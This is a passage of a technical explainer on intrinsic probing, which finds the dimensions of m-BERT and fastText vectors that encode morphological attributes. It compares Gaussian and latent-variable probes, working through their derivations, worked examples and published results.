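The probe also needs the probability of each value before anyone looks at the vector. This is a categorical distribution, meaning a list with one probability per value. In the English training data, the probabilities are 0.46 for present and 0.54 for past. Bayes' rule then combines the two parts:

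$$p(t \mid r) = \frac{p(r \mid t)\,p(t)}{\sum_{t'} p(r \mid t')\,p(t')}$$

The sum has one term per value, so it is quick to compute. Even case, the UniMorph attribute with the most values, has only 32, and most languages use far fewer.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues chose the Gaussian partly because it requires few assumptions, since it has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance.

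### Scoring a subset without retraining

To score a set $C$, the probe needs the distribution of the dimensions in $C$ alone, whatever values the others take. In general, this means integrating over all the other dimensions. For a Gaussian, the integral has a simple answer:

$$p(r_C \mid t) = \int \mathcal{N}(r \mid \mu_t, \Sigma_t)\, dr_{\bar{C}} = \mathcal{N}(r_C \mid \mu_{t,C},\, \Sigma_{t,CC})$$

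where $\bar{C}$ stands for the dimensions outside $C$. The vector $\mu_{t,C}$ contains the means of the dimensions in $C$, and $\Sigma_{t,CC}$ contains the rows and columns of the covariance matrix that belong to them. To score dimensions 3, 212 and 500, one keeps three means and a three-by-three block for each value and ignores the rest. This works because any group of coordinates of a Gaussian vector is itself Gaussian, and the means and covariances of those three dimensions are the same whether or not anyone measures the other 765.

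Torroba Hennigen and colleagues describe this step as taking constant time. Looking up the numbers does, but computing the density takes longer for larger sets of dimensions because it involves inverting the block. With at most 50 dimensions, this takes little compute. All their experiments, on 36 languages with both m-BERT and fastText, took less than three days on one graphics card.

### Why dimensions need scoring in groups

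Suppose that past and present verbs are equally common, and that two dimensions have means (1, 0) for past verbs and (−1, 0) for present ones. Within each tense, both dimensions have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The Gaussian probe then gives these results:

| Dimensions | Accuracy (%) | Information about tense (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 50 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 95 | 0.82 |

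Dimension 2 is useless by itself because it has the same distribution for both tenses, but it helps to interpret dimension 1. Suppose a verb has the values −0.5 and −1.5. From dimension 1 alone, the probability that it is past is only 27%, because −0.5 is closer to the present mean of −1 than to the past mean of 1. But dimension 2 is 1.5 below its mean and the correlation is 0.8, so we expect dimension 1 to be about 1.2 below its own mean for the verb's tense. Correcting for that turns −0.5 into 0.7, which is much closer to the past mean, and the probability of past rises to 98%. The correction reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.6, which raises the accuracy from 84% to 95%.

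A method that scored every dimension separately would rank dimension 2 last. Greedy selection finds the pair because it takes dimension 1 first and then tries dimension 2 alongside it.

The probe can benefit from the pair only because it models covariances. A simpler version that treated the dimensions as independent within each tense would get 84% from both together, the same as from dimension 1 alone. Modeling covariances requires many more parameters, though. For m-BERT, each value's Gaussian has 296,064 parameters, compared with 1,536 for the simpler version and 769 weights per value for a linear probe.

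The same example shows why an ordinary linear probe isn't decomposable. Its output is the log-odds of past, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of past to that of present. The best linear probe for both dimensions computes $5.56\,r_1 - 4.44\,r_2$. If we drop dimension 2, $5.56\,r_1$ remains, but the right formula for dimension 1 alone is $2\,r_1$, which is exactly what the Gaussian probe gives when we drop dimension 2. The truncated linear probe is right 84% of the time, but it is so overconfident that it estimates the information as 0.23 bits instead of 0.49.

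### Curved boundaries

Both tenses had the same covariance matrix in this example, which makes the boundary between them a straight line. In general, each value has its own matrix, and the log-odds are

$$\log\frac{p(\text{past} \mid r)}{p(\text{pres} \mid r)} = \log\frac{p(\text{past})}{p(\text{pres})} + \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{|\Sigma_{\text{pres}}|}{|\Sigma_{\text{past}}|} + \frac{1}{2}D_{\text{pres}}(r) - \frac{1}{2}D_{\text{past}}(r)$$

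where $D_t(r) = (r-\mu_t)^\top \Sigma_t^{-1}(r-\mu_t)$ is the squared distance from the mean relative to the spread. This is a quadratic function of $r$, so statisticians call the method quadratic discriminant analysis. With two dimensions, the boundary is a conic section, such as an ellipse, a parabola or a hyperbola.

A curved boundary lets the probe use differences in spread as well as in means. Suppose one dimension averages 0 for both tenses, with a standard deviation of 1 for past verbs and 3 for present ones. The Gaussian probe labels a verb past if its value is between −1.57 and 1.57 and present otherwise, which is right 74% of the time. A linear probe can split the values at only one point, so it is right at most 62% of the time. The Probeless score would be zero because the means are equal. Stańczak and colleagues think the curved boundaries explain why the Gaussian probe does well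 on small sets of dimensions.

### Too few words for the covariance matrix

The simplest way to fit the probe is maximum likelihood, which uses the mean and covariance matrix of the training vectors for each value. This fails if a value has fewer training words than there are dimensions. Just as two points in a plane always lie on a line, the 138 imperfective words in the Latin training data vary in at most 137 directions around their mean. Their estimated variance is zero in the other 631 directions, so the covariance matrix has no inverse and the density can't be computed. Irish plurals, with 177 training words, have the same problem.

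Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoid this by adding a prior, a distribution over the means and covariance matrices that were plausible before seeing the data. They use the Gaussian–inverse-Wishart prior:

$$p(\mu_t, \Sigma_t) = \mathcal{N}\!\big(\mu_t \mid \mu_0,\, \tfrac{1}{k_0}\Sigma_t\big) \times \mathrm{IW}(\Sigma_t \mid \Lambda_0, \nu_0)$$

The inverse-Wishart distribution, IW, is a distribution over covariance matrices. $\Lambda_0$ sets which matrices it favours and $\nu_0$ how strongly, and $\mu_0$ and $k_0$ do the same for the mean. After seeing $N$ training words with average $\bar{r}$, the distribution has the same form with updated parameters:

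$$k_n = k_0 + N, \qquad \nu_n = \nu_0 + N, \qquad \mu_n = \frac{k_0\mu_0 + N\bar{r}}{k_n}$$

$$\Lambda_n = \Lambda_0 + S + \frac{k_0 N}{k_0 + N}(\bar{r}-\mu_0)(\bar{r}-\mu_0)^\top, \qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^{N}(r^{(i)}-\bar{r})(r^{(i)}-\bar{r})^\top$$

The probe then uses the single most probable mean and covariance matrix under this updated distribution, known as the posterior mode. With $d$ dimensions, these are

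$$\mu_t^\star = \mu_n, \qquad \Sigma_t^\star = \frac{\Lambda_n}{\nu_n + d + 2}$$

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues set $\mu_0$ to the average of the data, $\Lambda_0$ to its covariance matrix with the off-diagonal entries set to zero, $\nu_0$ to $d+2$ and $k_0$ to 0.01. The diagonal matrix $\Lambda_0$ adds some variance in every direction, so $\Sigma_t^\star$ always has an inverse. The settings follow earlier work, including Fraley and Raftery's *Bayesian Regularization for Normal Mixture Estimation and Model-Based Clustering* (2007). Fraley and Raftery wanted a prior with only a small fraction of the weight of one observation, which would prevent singular matrices and otherwise give results similar to maximum likelihood.

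NeuroX, a software library for analysing neurons, includes a version of the probe that computes the prior for each value from that value's own words. This makes $\mu_0$ equal to $\bar{r}$, so the last term of $\Lambda_n$ vanishes and $k_0$ has no effect on the estimate. The code also adds a correction to the diagonal if the matrix has a negative eigenvalue, which can happen here only through rounding. More importantly for the results, NeuroX's ranking function selects neurons by their score on the training data, whereas Torroba Hennigen and colleagues use separate validation data.

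The search could usually run without the prior. It stops at 50 dimensions, and every value has at least 100 different training words, so maximum likelihood would normally give an invertible covariance matrix for each set of dimensions. The estimate could still be poor, because a 50-by-50 covariance matrix has 1,275 distinct entries. The prior is essential for scoring the full vector, which Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also do.

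### A side effect of the posterior mode

The posterior mode makes the Gaussians too narrow. With the prior computed as in NeuroX, the formulas above reduce the variance of each dimension from the ordinary estimate $\hat\sigma^2$ to

$$\sigma^{\star 2} = \frac{N}{N + 2d + 4}\,\hat\sigma^2$$

Because the probe is fitted once on the whole vector, $d$ is 768 (300 for fastText) even when the probe scores a single dimension. The table gives the percentage of the variance that remains, using the training counts of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues.

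| Value | Training words | Variance left, m-BERT (%) | Variance left, fastText (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish nominative | 25,818 | 94 | 98 |
| English past | 9,359 | 86 | 94 |
| English present | 8,129 | 84 | 93 |
| Finnish translative | 1,206 | 44 | 67 |
| Latin perfective | 689 | 31 | 53 |
| Latin imperfective | 138 | 8 | 19 |

Gaussians that are too narrow make the probe overconfident. For example, a dimension might have a mean of 1 for one value of the property and −1 for the other, with a variance of 1 for both. If the probe has 171 training words per value and its estimated variance is only 10% of the true variance, its log-odds are ten times too large. Accuracy is still 84%, but the estimated information falls from 0.49 bits to −1.43 bits.

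Rare values are affected more, which biases the probe towards common ones. Held-out words with a rare value often fall outside that value's narrow Gaussian, where the wider Gaussian of a common value has a higher density. Adding a dimension that has the same distribution for Latin perfective and imperfective words multiplies the odds of perfective by about 45 on average (geometric mean), when it should leave them unchanged. For the Finnish nominative against the translative, which marks a change of state, the factor is only 1.25 per dimension, but it compounds to about 80,000 over 50 dimensions. English tense is hardly affected, because its two values have similar numbers of words.

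If Torroba Hennigen and colleagues computed the estimate as they describe it, this may partly explain why their probe did no better on Latin than always giving the most common answer. It also means that comparisons between m-BERT and fastText on small treebanks favour fastText, whose variances shrink less.

One easy remedy is to use the posterior mean of the covariance matrix, which is $\Lambda_n / (N+1)$ with these settings and leaves the variances almost unchanged. Another is a fully Bayesian probe, which would average its predictions over all plausible means and covariance matrices instead of picking one. Each Gaussian would then become a Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues left this to future work because the posterior mode seemed sufficient. In *Inferring a Gaussian distribution*, Minka (1998) had reported that the Bayesian method did better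 than maximum likelihood in a simulated classification experiment.

### Dimensions that are not Gaussian

Bayes' rule gives the right probabilities only if the distributions that go into it are right. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues agreed with a reviewer that word vectors are unlikely to be Gaussian.

For example, a dimension might carry no information about tense but occasionally take extreme values. A few such values in the training data could make its estimated standard deviation 1 for past verbs and 1.2 for present ones. This difference hardly matters for most words. But for a past verb with a value of 10, it makes the present about 3.6 million times more likely than the past, giving the probe a loss of about 22 bits. One such verb in every hundred words would raise the average loss by about 0.2 bits but lower accuracy by at most one percentage point. If the dimension were Gaussian,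 a value of 10 would almost never occur.

This kind of misfit can make the estimated information fall when the search adds a dimension. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues attribute the decline in their NMI curves for case to it. The narrow Gaussians of rare grammatical cases could produce the same decline, and we can't tell from the curves which cause matters more.

Stańczak and colleagues later found much larger drops when they scored random subsets of m-BERT's dimensions instead of selected ones. The Gaussian probe's NMI averaged −0.15 with 10 dimensions, −1.20 with 50 and −1,067 with all 768, although its accuracy tended to be higher than that of the other probes they tested. They see this as support for the view that some dimensions are not Gaussian, and as a sign of poor calibration, meaning that the probe's confidence doesn't match how often it is right. For an attribute with one bit of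 entropy, the last figure corresponds to a loss of about a thousand bits per word. The poor fit of the Gaussian's tails probably explains only part of this loss. With 768 dimensions, the estimated covariance matrix can have many directions with almost no variance, and the probe assigns an extremely low density to a held-out word that differs from the training words along one of those directions.

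LBNMI keeps such drops out of the results, but it cannot correct the choice of dimensions. The Gaussian probe selects dimensions that are both informative and close to Gaussian, so it can miss others that encode the attribute just as well. For Portuguese number, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found two fastText dimensions that together help to separate singular from plural but whose joint distribution is visibly not Gaussian. The Gaussian probe had not favoured this pair, which they found by modelling the vectors for each value with a mixture of a Gaussian and a Cauchy distribution, the latter having heavy tails that accommodate extreme values. A Gaussian–Cauchy mixture could in principle be decomposable too, since a multivariate Cauchy distribution also keeps its form when one drops dimensions, but fitting the mixture takes repeated passes over the data instead of a single calculation.

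## The latent-variable probe

The Gaussian probe can score any subset of dimensions because it models how the vectors are distributed, but it fails where that model is wrong. In *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, Stańczak and colleagues avoid modeling the distribution by training an ordinary classifier on a random subset of the dimensions at each step. The classifier uses a single set of weights to predict the attribute as well as possible from whichever dimensions it receives. Greedy selection can then use those weights to score any set of dimensions without retraining.

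A classifier with 768 inputs needs a number in each of them, so Stańczak and colleagues set the absent dimensions to zero. Their classifier is linear in most of the experiments. Write $W$ for its weights and $m_C$ for a list that has a 1 for every dimension in the set $C$ and a 0 for every other. Leaving out constant terms, the probe's probabilities are

$$p_\theta(t \mid r_C) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W (m_C \odot r)\big)_t$$

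where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, $\theta$ stands for all the probe's parameters, and the softmax turns one score per value into probabilities that sum to 1. An absent dimension adds nothing to any score.

Setting a dimension to zero is not quite the same as treating its value as unknown. If a dimension averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1, replacing its value with zero moves the scores as much as a value five standard deviations below average would. Subtracting each dimension's average from the vectors before training would avoid this.

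The procedure resembles dropout, which also sets random inputs to zero during training. But dropout is meant to improve predictions from the complete input, whereas the purpose here is to make predictions from incomplete inputs.

### What random subsets change

The two correlated dimensions from the discussion of the Gaussian probe illustrate the effect of this training. Dimension 1 separates past from present verbs. Dimension 2 doesn't help alone, but because it is correlated with dimension 1, it helps correct the noise in dimension 1. The best log-odds of past are $5.56\,r_1 - 4.44\,r_2$ using both dimensions and $2\,r_1$ using dimension 1 alone.

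If each dimension has a 50% chance of appearing at each training step, then with unlimited data the probe converges to about $2.10\,r_1 - 0.54\,r_2$. The table shows how many bits of information about tense each of three training methods would find.

| Dimensions shown | A new probe for each set | One probe, trained on both dimensions | One probe, trained on random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
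| 2 | 0 | −1.76 | −0.05 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.61 |

The large negative weight on dimension 2 is useful only for correcting dimension 1. When dimension 1 is missing, the weight makes the probe's guesses highly confident. Training on random subsets penalizes this confidence, so the weight shrinks. The probe becomes reliable on single dimensions but loses a quarter of the information in the pair. Its accuracy on the pair is 89%, compared with 95% for a probe trained on the pair alone.

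This loss would not occur if the two dimensions varied independently within each tense. Each dimension's best weight would then be the same with or without the other, so one set of weights could be right for every subset.

### A bound on the likelihood

Stańczak and colleagues derive this training method from a probability model in which the subset is a latent variable, meaning a quantity that affects the outcome but that nobody observes. The model first draws a set $C$ from a prior distribution $p(C)$ and then predicts the attribute from the dimensions in that set. Since we don't know which set it drew, the probability of a value is an average over all of them:

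$$p_\theta(t \mid r) = \sum_{C} p_\theta(t \mid r_C)\, p(C)$$

The prior is uniform, so every set has the same probability. The natural way to fit $\theta$ is to maximise the logarithm of this average, summed over the training words, but each average has $2^{768}$ terms, one for each subset of m-BERT's dimensions, which is too many to compute.

Variational inference replaces a sum like this with a lower bound that is easier to maximise. It introduces a second distribution over sets, $q_\phi(C)$, with parameters $\phi$ of its own. Multiplying and dividing each term by $q_\phi(C)$ changes nothing, but it turns the sum into an expectation under $q_\phi$:

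$$\log \sum_{C} p_\theta(t \mid r_C)\,p(C) = \log \sum_C q_\phi(C)\,\frac{p_\theta(t \mid r_C)\,p(C)}{q_\phi(C)} = \log \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\!\left[\frac{p_\theta(t \mid r_C)\,p(C)}{q_\phi(C)}\right]$$

The next step uses Jensen's inequality. Because the logarithm curves downwards, the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. Moving the logarithm inside the expectation therefore gives a lower bound, which splits into three parts:

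$$\log p_\theta(t \mid r) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\big[\log p_\theta(t \mid r_C)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\big[\log p(C)\big] + \mathrm{H}(q_\phi)$$

The first part rewards sets from which the probe predicts the right value. With a uniform prior, the second is constant (−768 bits for m-BERT), so it doesn't affect training. The third is the entropy of $q_\phi$, which is highest when every set is equally likely.

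Suppose there were only two sets, and the probe gave the correct tense of a verb a probability of 0.9 from one and 0.4 from the other. With a uniform prior, the average is 0.65, and its logarithm is −0.62 bits. If $q_\phi$ is also uniform, the second and third parts cancel, and the bound is the average of −0.15 and −1.32, or −0.74 bits. If $q_\phi$ instead gave the sets probabilities of 9/13 and 4/13, in proportion to 0.9 and 0.4, the bound would be exact for this verb. But the same $q_\phi$ must be used for every word in the training data, so the bound is normally loose.

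The linear probe of Dalvi and colleagues, evaluated with zeros in place of the missing dimensions, is a special case of the latent-variable probe. If $q_\phi$ always draws the full set of 768 dimensions, its entropy is zero and the expectation has one term, $\log p_\theta(t \mid r)$. Maximising the bound is then ordinary training on the whole vector. In the example above, this gives the probe that does perfectly well with both dimensions but badly with either alone.

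### Two ways to sample subsets

A distribution over $2^{768}$ sets needs a compact description. Stańczak and colleagues tried two from survey statistics, where the task is to sample people or households. Both give each dimension $d$ a positive weight $w_d = \exp(\phi_d)$, and a higher weight makes the dimension more likely to appear in the sampled set.

Poisson sampling decides on each dimension separately, as if by flipping a biased coin. Dimension $d$ appears with probability $\pi_d = w_d/(1+w_d)$, so the probability of a whole set is

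$$q_\phi(C) = \prod_{d \in C} \pi_d \;\times\; \prod_{d \notin C} (1-\pi_d)$$

Conditional Poisson sampling fixes the size of the set in advance. Among sets of size $k$, it makes the probability of each proportional to the product of its weights:

$$q_\phi(C \mid |C| = k) = \frac{\prod_{d \in C} w_d}{Z_k}, \qquad Z_k = \sum_{|C'| = k}\; \prod_{d \in C'} w_d$$

Stańczak and colleagues draw $k$ uniformly, so every size from 1 to 768 is equally likely, although one could choose or learn another distribution.

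For example, three dimensions with weights 3, 1 and 1/3 appear with probabilities 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 under Poisson sampling. If we condition on drawing exactly two, the products of the weights are 3 for dimensions 1 and 2, 1 for dimensions 1 and 3, and 1/3 for dimensions 2 and 3. These add up to 13/3, so the pairs have probabilities of 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13. Dimension 1 appears in two of the pairs, with a total probability of 12/13. The table shows the probability of every set under the two schemes, with sizes 1, 2 and 3 equally likely under conditional Poisson sampling.

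| Set | Poisson (%) | Conditional Poisson (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 28.1 | 23.1 |
| 2 | 9.4 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 1 and 2 | 28.1 | 23.1 |
| 1 and 3 | 9.4 | 7.7 |
| 2 and 3 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| All three | 9.4 | 33.3 |

The two schemes look similar with three dimensions but are very different with 768. The number of dimensions in a Poisson sample has a standard deviation of at most 13.9, whatever the weights. If every weight is 1, the average size is 384 and almost all samples have between 340 and 430 dimensions, so the probe is practically never trained on a set of ten or on the full vector. Conditional Poisson sampling with uniform sizes draws a set of 50 or fewer about one time in fifteen. This ought to be an advantage, because greedy selection only scores sets of up to 50 dimensions.

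The price is more computation. The entropy of a Poisson sample is the sum of the entropies of the separate coins (2.62 bits in the example), which takes 768 additions for m-BERT. Conditional Poisson sampling needs $Z_k$, a sum over every set of size $k$. A dynamic program can compute it without listing the sets, because each set of size $k$ drawn from the first $j$ dimensions either leaves out dimension $j$ or combines it with a set of size $k-1$ from the dimensions before it:

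$$Z_{k,\,j} = Z_{k,\,j-1} + w_j\, Z_{k-1,\,j-1}$$

In the example, the first two dimensions allow one pair, with product 3. Adding the third dimension gives $3 + \tfrac{1}{3}(3+1) = 13/3$, as before. The calculation takes on the order of $768k$ steps, and computing the entropy and its gradient takes on the order of $768^2$ steps.

### Training the weights

The bound still contains an expectation over all the sets, but a handful of random ones is enough to estimate its gradient. Because $q_\phi$ doesn't depend on the probe's parameters $\theta$, the gradient passes inside the expectation:

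$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\big[\log p_\theta(t \mid r_C)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(t \mid r_C)\big] \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta\big(t \mid r_{C^{(m)}}\big)$$

This is a Monte Carlo estimate, which replaces an exact average with the average of a random sample. Stańczak and colleagues draw $M = 5$ sets, which worked adequately in small trials. (They print the sum without the factor $1/M$. Taken literally, that would make the estimate five times too large relative to the entropy term.)

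Suppose a linear probe assigns "slept" a 0.7 probability of being past tense, and dimension 212 of the word's representation has the value 2. If dimension 212 is in the sampled set, the gradient for its "past" weight is the 0.3 shortfall in probability times 2, or 0.6, so the weight increases. If the dimension is not in the set, its input is zero and the prediction contributes nothing to that weight's gradient.

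Learning which dimensions to sample is harder. The parameters $\phi$ affect the prediction only through a random choice to include a dimension or leave it out, and a choice like that has no derivative. The REINFORCE method, from reinforcement learning, avoids the problem by differentiating the probability of the set instead. Since $\nabla q = q\,\nabla \log q$,

$$\nabla_\phi \sum_C q_\phi(C) \log p_\theta(t \mid r_C) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\big[\log p_\theta(t \mid r_C)\; \nabla_\phi \log q_\phi(C)\big]$$

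and the same five sets can estimate the right-hand side. Under Poisson sampling, the derivative of $\log q_\phi(C)$ with respect to $\phi_d$ is $1 - \pi_d$ if the set contains dimension $d$ and $-\pi_d$ if it doesn't. Averaging over all sets gives

$$\pi_d\,(1-\pi_d)\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta \mid d \in C\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta \mid d \notin C\big]\Big)$$

A dimension's weight tends to rise if the probe does better with it than without it. If the average log-probability of the correct tense is −0.5 with a dimension and −0.8 without it, and the dimension appears 75% of the time, the gradient is 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.3, or about 0.056. The gradient estimate is unbiased, but it must be very noisy, because the effect of one dimension is hard to isolate while the other 767 are also changing.

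More dimensions usually improve predictions, so this gradient pushes Poisson sampling towards larger sets. The entropy term counteracts this for any dimension included more than half the time, because entropy is highest when the probability of inclusion is one half. Stańczak and colleagues multiply this term by 0.01, which they found slightly improved the performance of both versions.

The full entropy term would probably be a hindrance because it is large compared with the gain from better predictions. Raising one dimension's probability of appearing from 50% to 90% lowers the entropy by 0.53 bits, and the bound includes the entropy once for every training word. Predicting the tense of an English verb perfectly instead of guessing adds only 1 bit per word. At full strength, the entropy would therefore keep nearly all the weights close to 1, regardless of how useful the dimensions were. With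 the factor of 0.01, the same change in probability lowers the entropy term by only 0.005 bits per word.

The scaled objective is still a lower bound on the log-likelihood. The entropy of a discrete distribution is never negative, so keeping only one hundredth of it can't raise the objective. The bound becomes looser by 99% of the entropy, which can be as much as 760 bits per word, and this makes it too loose to measure information. The reported mutual information comes instead from the trained probe's cross-entropy on held-out words, which gives a valid bound regardless of how the probe was trained.

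Training lasts at most 2,000 passes over the data and stops early after 50 passes without improvement. Every probe except the Gaussian one uses the same elastic-net penalties as Dalvi and colleagues. In a preliminary search, the exact penalties hardly mattered unless they were extreme. The sampling weights are used only during training. Greedy selection then scores each set of dimensions by the probe's log-likelihood on the validation data.

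### Four probes on random subsets

Stańczak and colleagues compared both versions with the Gaussian probe and with the linear probe trained on the full vector. They tested all four on m-BERT's representations for 29 language-attribute pairs across Arabic, English, Finnish, Polish, Portuguese and Russian. For each of five sizes, from 10 to 500, they scored every probe on 100 random subsets of the dimensions. They also scored the probes on the full vector. The table gives the average NMI (1 is a perfect score).

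| Probe | 10 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional Poisson | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Poisson | −0.18 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Linear | −0.28 | −0.18 | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Gaussian | −0.15 | −1.20 | −3.97 | −61.70 | −413.80 | −1,067.08 |

The linear probe scores best on the full vector, 0.78 against 0.71, because it was trained only on full vectors. With 100 dimensions or fewer, its average score is below zero, which is worse than ignoring the vector. At every size up to 500 dimensions, Conditional Poisson beat the linear probe in at least 98% of the comparisons, and Poisson beat it in at least 95%.

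The two latent-variable probes score nearly the same with 250 or more dimensions, and the gap between them widens as the sets get smaller. One would expect this if Poisson sampling rarely produces small sets. The scores of Conditional Poisson also vary far less. With ten dimensions, their standard deviation is 0.03, compared with 0.28 for Poisson and 0.35 for the linear probe.

The Gaussian probe's low averages are misleading for small sets of dimensions. It did better than conditional Poisson in half of the comparisons with ten dimensions and in 42% of those with 50. Its average at 50 is −1.20, with a standard deviation of 2.82, because some of its failures are very large. Its accuracy tended to be higher than that of the latent-variable probes, so the problem is the poor calibration described earlier.

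This may be partly because Stańczak and colleagues also fit the Gaussian probe using the posterior mode, which can make the Gaussians too narrow. A different estimate of the covariance matrix might have reduced the worst losses without changing accuracy much. It probably wouldn't have fixed the scores on hundreds of dimensions, where the Gaussian probe did worse than conditional Poisson almost every time.

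Random subsets are a fair test of whether a probe can score any set of dimensions, but researchers looking for informative dimensions mostly care about small sets of good ones. When Stańczak and colleagues used each probe to select dimensions greedily, the probes' scores were closer. With few dimensions, conditional Poisson and the Gaussian probe performed about equally well, and the Gaussian probe often had slightly higher NMI. As the sets grew, the Gaussian probe fell far behind. Conditional Poisson beat the linear probe at every size and was slightly better than Poisson for the first 20 dimensions. The probes differed less in accuracy, presumably because accuracy doesn't measure a probe's confidence.

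These results give little reason to replace the Gaussian probe when a search stops after a few dimensions. The latent-variable probe is better for tracking how information accumulates over 50 or more dimensions. Stańczak and colleagues recommend the Poisson version for large experiments because it takes less computation to train, although conditional Poisson gives a tighter estimate.

### The price of shared weights

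The obvious way to judge a probe that works for every subset is to compare it with a new probe trained for each subset. Stańczak and colleagues did this for six of the 29 pairs, chosen at random with one from each language: English number, Portuguese gender, Polish tense, Russian voice, Arabic case and Finnish tense. They call the retrained probe the upper bound, in the sense that a probe with shared weights can hardly expect to beat it. Its score is still a lower bound on the mutual information. These are the averages over 100 random subsets of each size, with the full vector in the last column:

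| Probe | 10 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained for each set | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Conditional Poisson | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Poisson | −0.10 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

With 50 dimensions, conditional Poisson scores 0.21 and the retrained probe scores 0.36. Stańczak and colleagues attribute the difference to sharing parameters across all subsets. Conditional Poisson therefore misses more than 40% of the information that a linear probe could extract from those dimensions. The gap is widest at 100 dimensions, almost closes at 500, and widens again on the full vector, which is only one of the 768 subset sizes that conditional Poisson must handle.

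The made-up example suggests that sharing weights loses a larger share of the information in some sets than in others, which can change their order and therefore which dimensions are chosen. No information is lost when dimensions provide independent evidence, but a lot is lost when they are useful only in combination. Suppose we add a third dimension that averages 0.9 for past verbs and −0.9 for present ones, with a variance of 1 and no correlation with the other two within each tense. Together with dimension 1, it provides about 0.69 bits. Dimensions 1 and 2 together hold 0.82 bits, but a linear probe with shared weights recovers only about 0.6 bits. Greedy selection would therefore take dimension 3 after dimension 1, although dimension 2 is the better partner. The Gaussian probe would choose dimension 2, because it computes the proper weights for each set from the covariances.

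How often this happens in m-BERT depends on how strongly its dimensions are correlated within each value of an attribute. A direct test would be to run a full greedy search with the retrained probe on a few attributes and check whether it picks the same dimensions as the shared probe, though this would take a lot of computation.

A more flexible probe might lose less. The bound holds for any form of classifier, so the same training works for any network that gradient descent can fit. A network with hidden layers could learn to adjust to missing dimensions, because real vectors almost never contain an exact zero, so a zero indicates that the dimension is missing. It can also learn curved boundaries, as the Gaussian probe does. But Stańczak and colleagues trained multilayer versions of their probe and found only modest advantages over the linear one, which suggests that the form of the classifier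 isn't the main limitation.

### A good score and the right dimensions

All of these comparisons rank probes by how much information they find in a given set of dimensions, but intrinsic probing aims to find the right set. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* acknowledges that a tighter estimate of mutual information doesn't show that a probe has found the right dimensions. Stańczak and colleagues say they know of no easy way to evaluate this systematically and without bias on a large scale. They rely on the estimates and inspect the selected dimensions by hand.

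In their results, the retrained probe scores 0.36 on 50 random dimensions and 0.81 on all 768, so a random fifteenth of the vector yields over 40% of what a linear probe can find in the whole. With 250 random dimensions, it gets 86%. Many different sets of dimensions can evidently support good predictions of the same attribute, so a probe's high score on the set that a search selected doesn't show that m-BERT encodes the attribute in that set specifically.

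*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) found the same thing with another method, for whether a whole sentence is grammatical. It selected neurons with the LASSO, a linear probe whose penalty on absolute weights drives most of them to zero, and then trained a new probe on the selected neurons. This avoids shared weights, since only a few sets of neurons need a probe. The new probes worked well even with 0.01% of the neurons, or about ten. Probes trained on random sets of the same size, averaged over 30 draws, also picked up the signal, but the selected neurons did better, and their lead grew as the sets got smaller.

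A random baseline makes a score on selected dimensions much easier to interpret. If 50 selected dimensions reach an NMI of 0.6 and 50 random ones reach 0.36, the selected dimensions are unusually informative, but other dimensions also encode the attribute.

### Later uses

Two later studies used the probe without changing its objective. Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022), in *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, applied the Poisson version to 43 languages and 14 attributes in m-BERT and two sizes of XLM-R, another multilingual model. They chose this version because it takes less computation than conditional Poisson and performs about as well. They describe the goal as finding the set of dimensions with the highest posterior probability. With a uniform prior, that set also has the highest log-likelihood, so the search is the same as before.

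They did change the data, dividing it by lemma, the dictionary form of a word, so that "sleeps" and "slept" always end up in the same part. A probe then can't succeed on the test words by remembering their lemmas from training. They also report choosing dimensions by log-likelihood on the test data instead of the validation data. This choice would inflate a score reported on the same words, but their main results concern which dimensions the languages share.

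Wang, Minervini and Ponti (2024), in *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training*, extended the method from finished models to versions saved during training. They probed BLOOM, a multilingual text-generation model, at three sizes from 560 million to 1.7 billion parameters. They too used Poisson sampling, a linear probe with absent dimensions set to zero, and data split by lemma, but they selected dimensions greedily on validation data.

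The largest of these models has 2,048 dimensions per vector. A greedy search for 50 of them scores 101,175 sets, almost three times as many as for m-BERT, and Wang and colleagues needed a separate search for each attribute, language, layer and saved version they examined. Retraining a probe for every set would have been impractical. The larger vectors also make Poisson sampling more attractive, because going from 768 to 2,048 dimensions multiplies the computation needed for its entropy by about 2.7, compared with about seven for conditional Poisson sampling.

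## Whether selecting dimensions answers the capacity problem

Selecting dimensions only partly answers the capacity problem. Extrinsic probing uses a probe's score to argue that m-BERT encodes tense, and this argument is undermined if the probe learns part of the task by itself. Intrinsic probing uses the score to compare sets of dimensions, and that comparison can be sound even if the probe learns part of the task. However, searching for dimensions adds another kind of overfitting, and Antverg and Belinkov found in an experiment that the choice of probe can matter more than the choice of dimensions.

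### What cancels in a comparison

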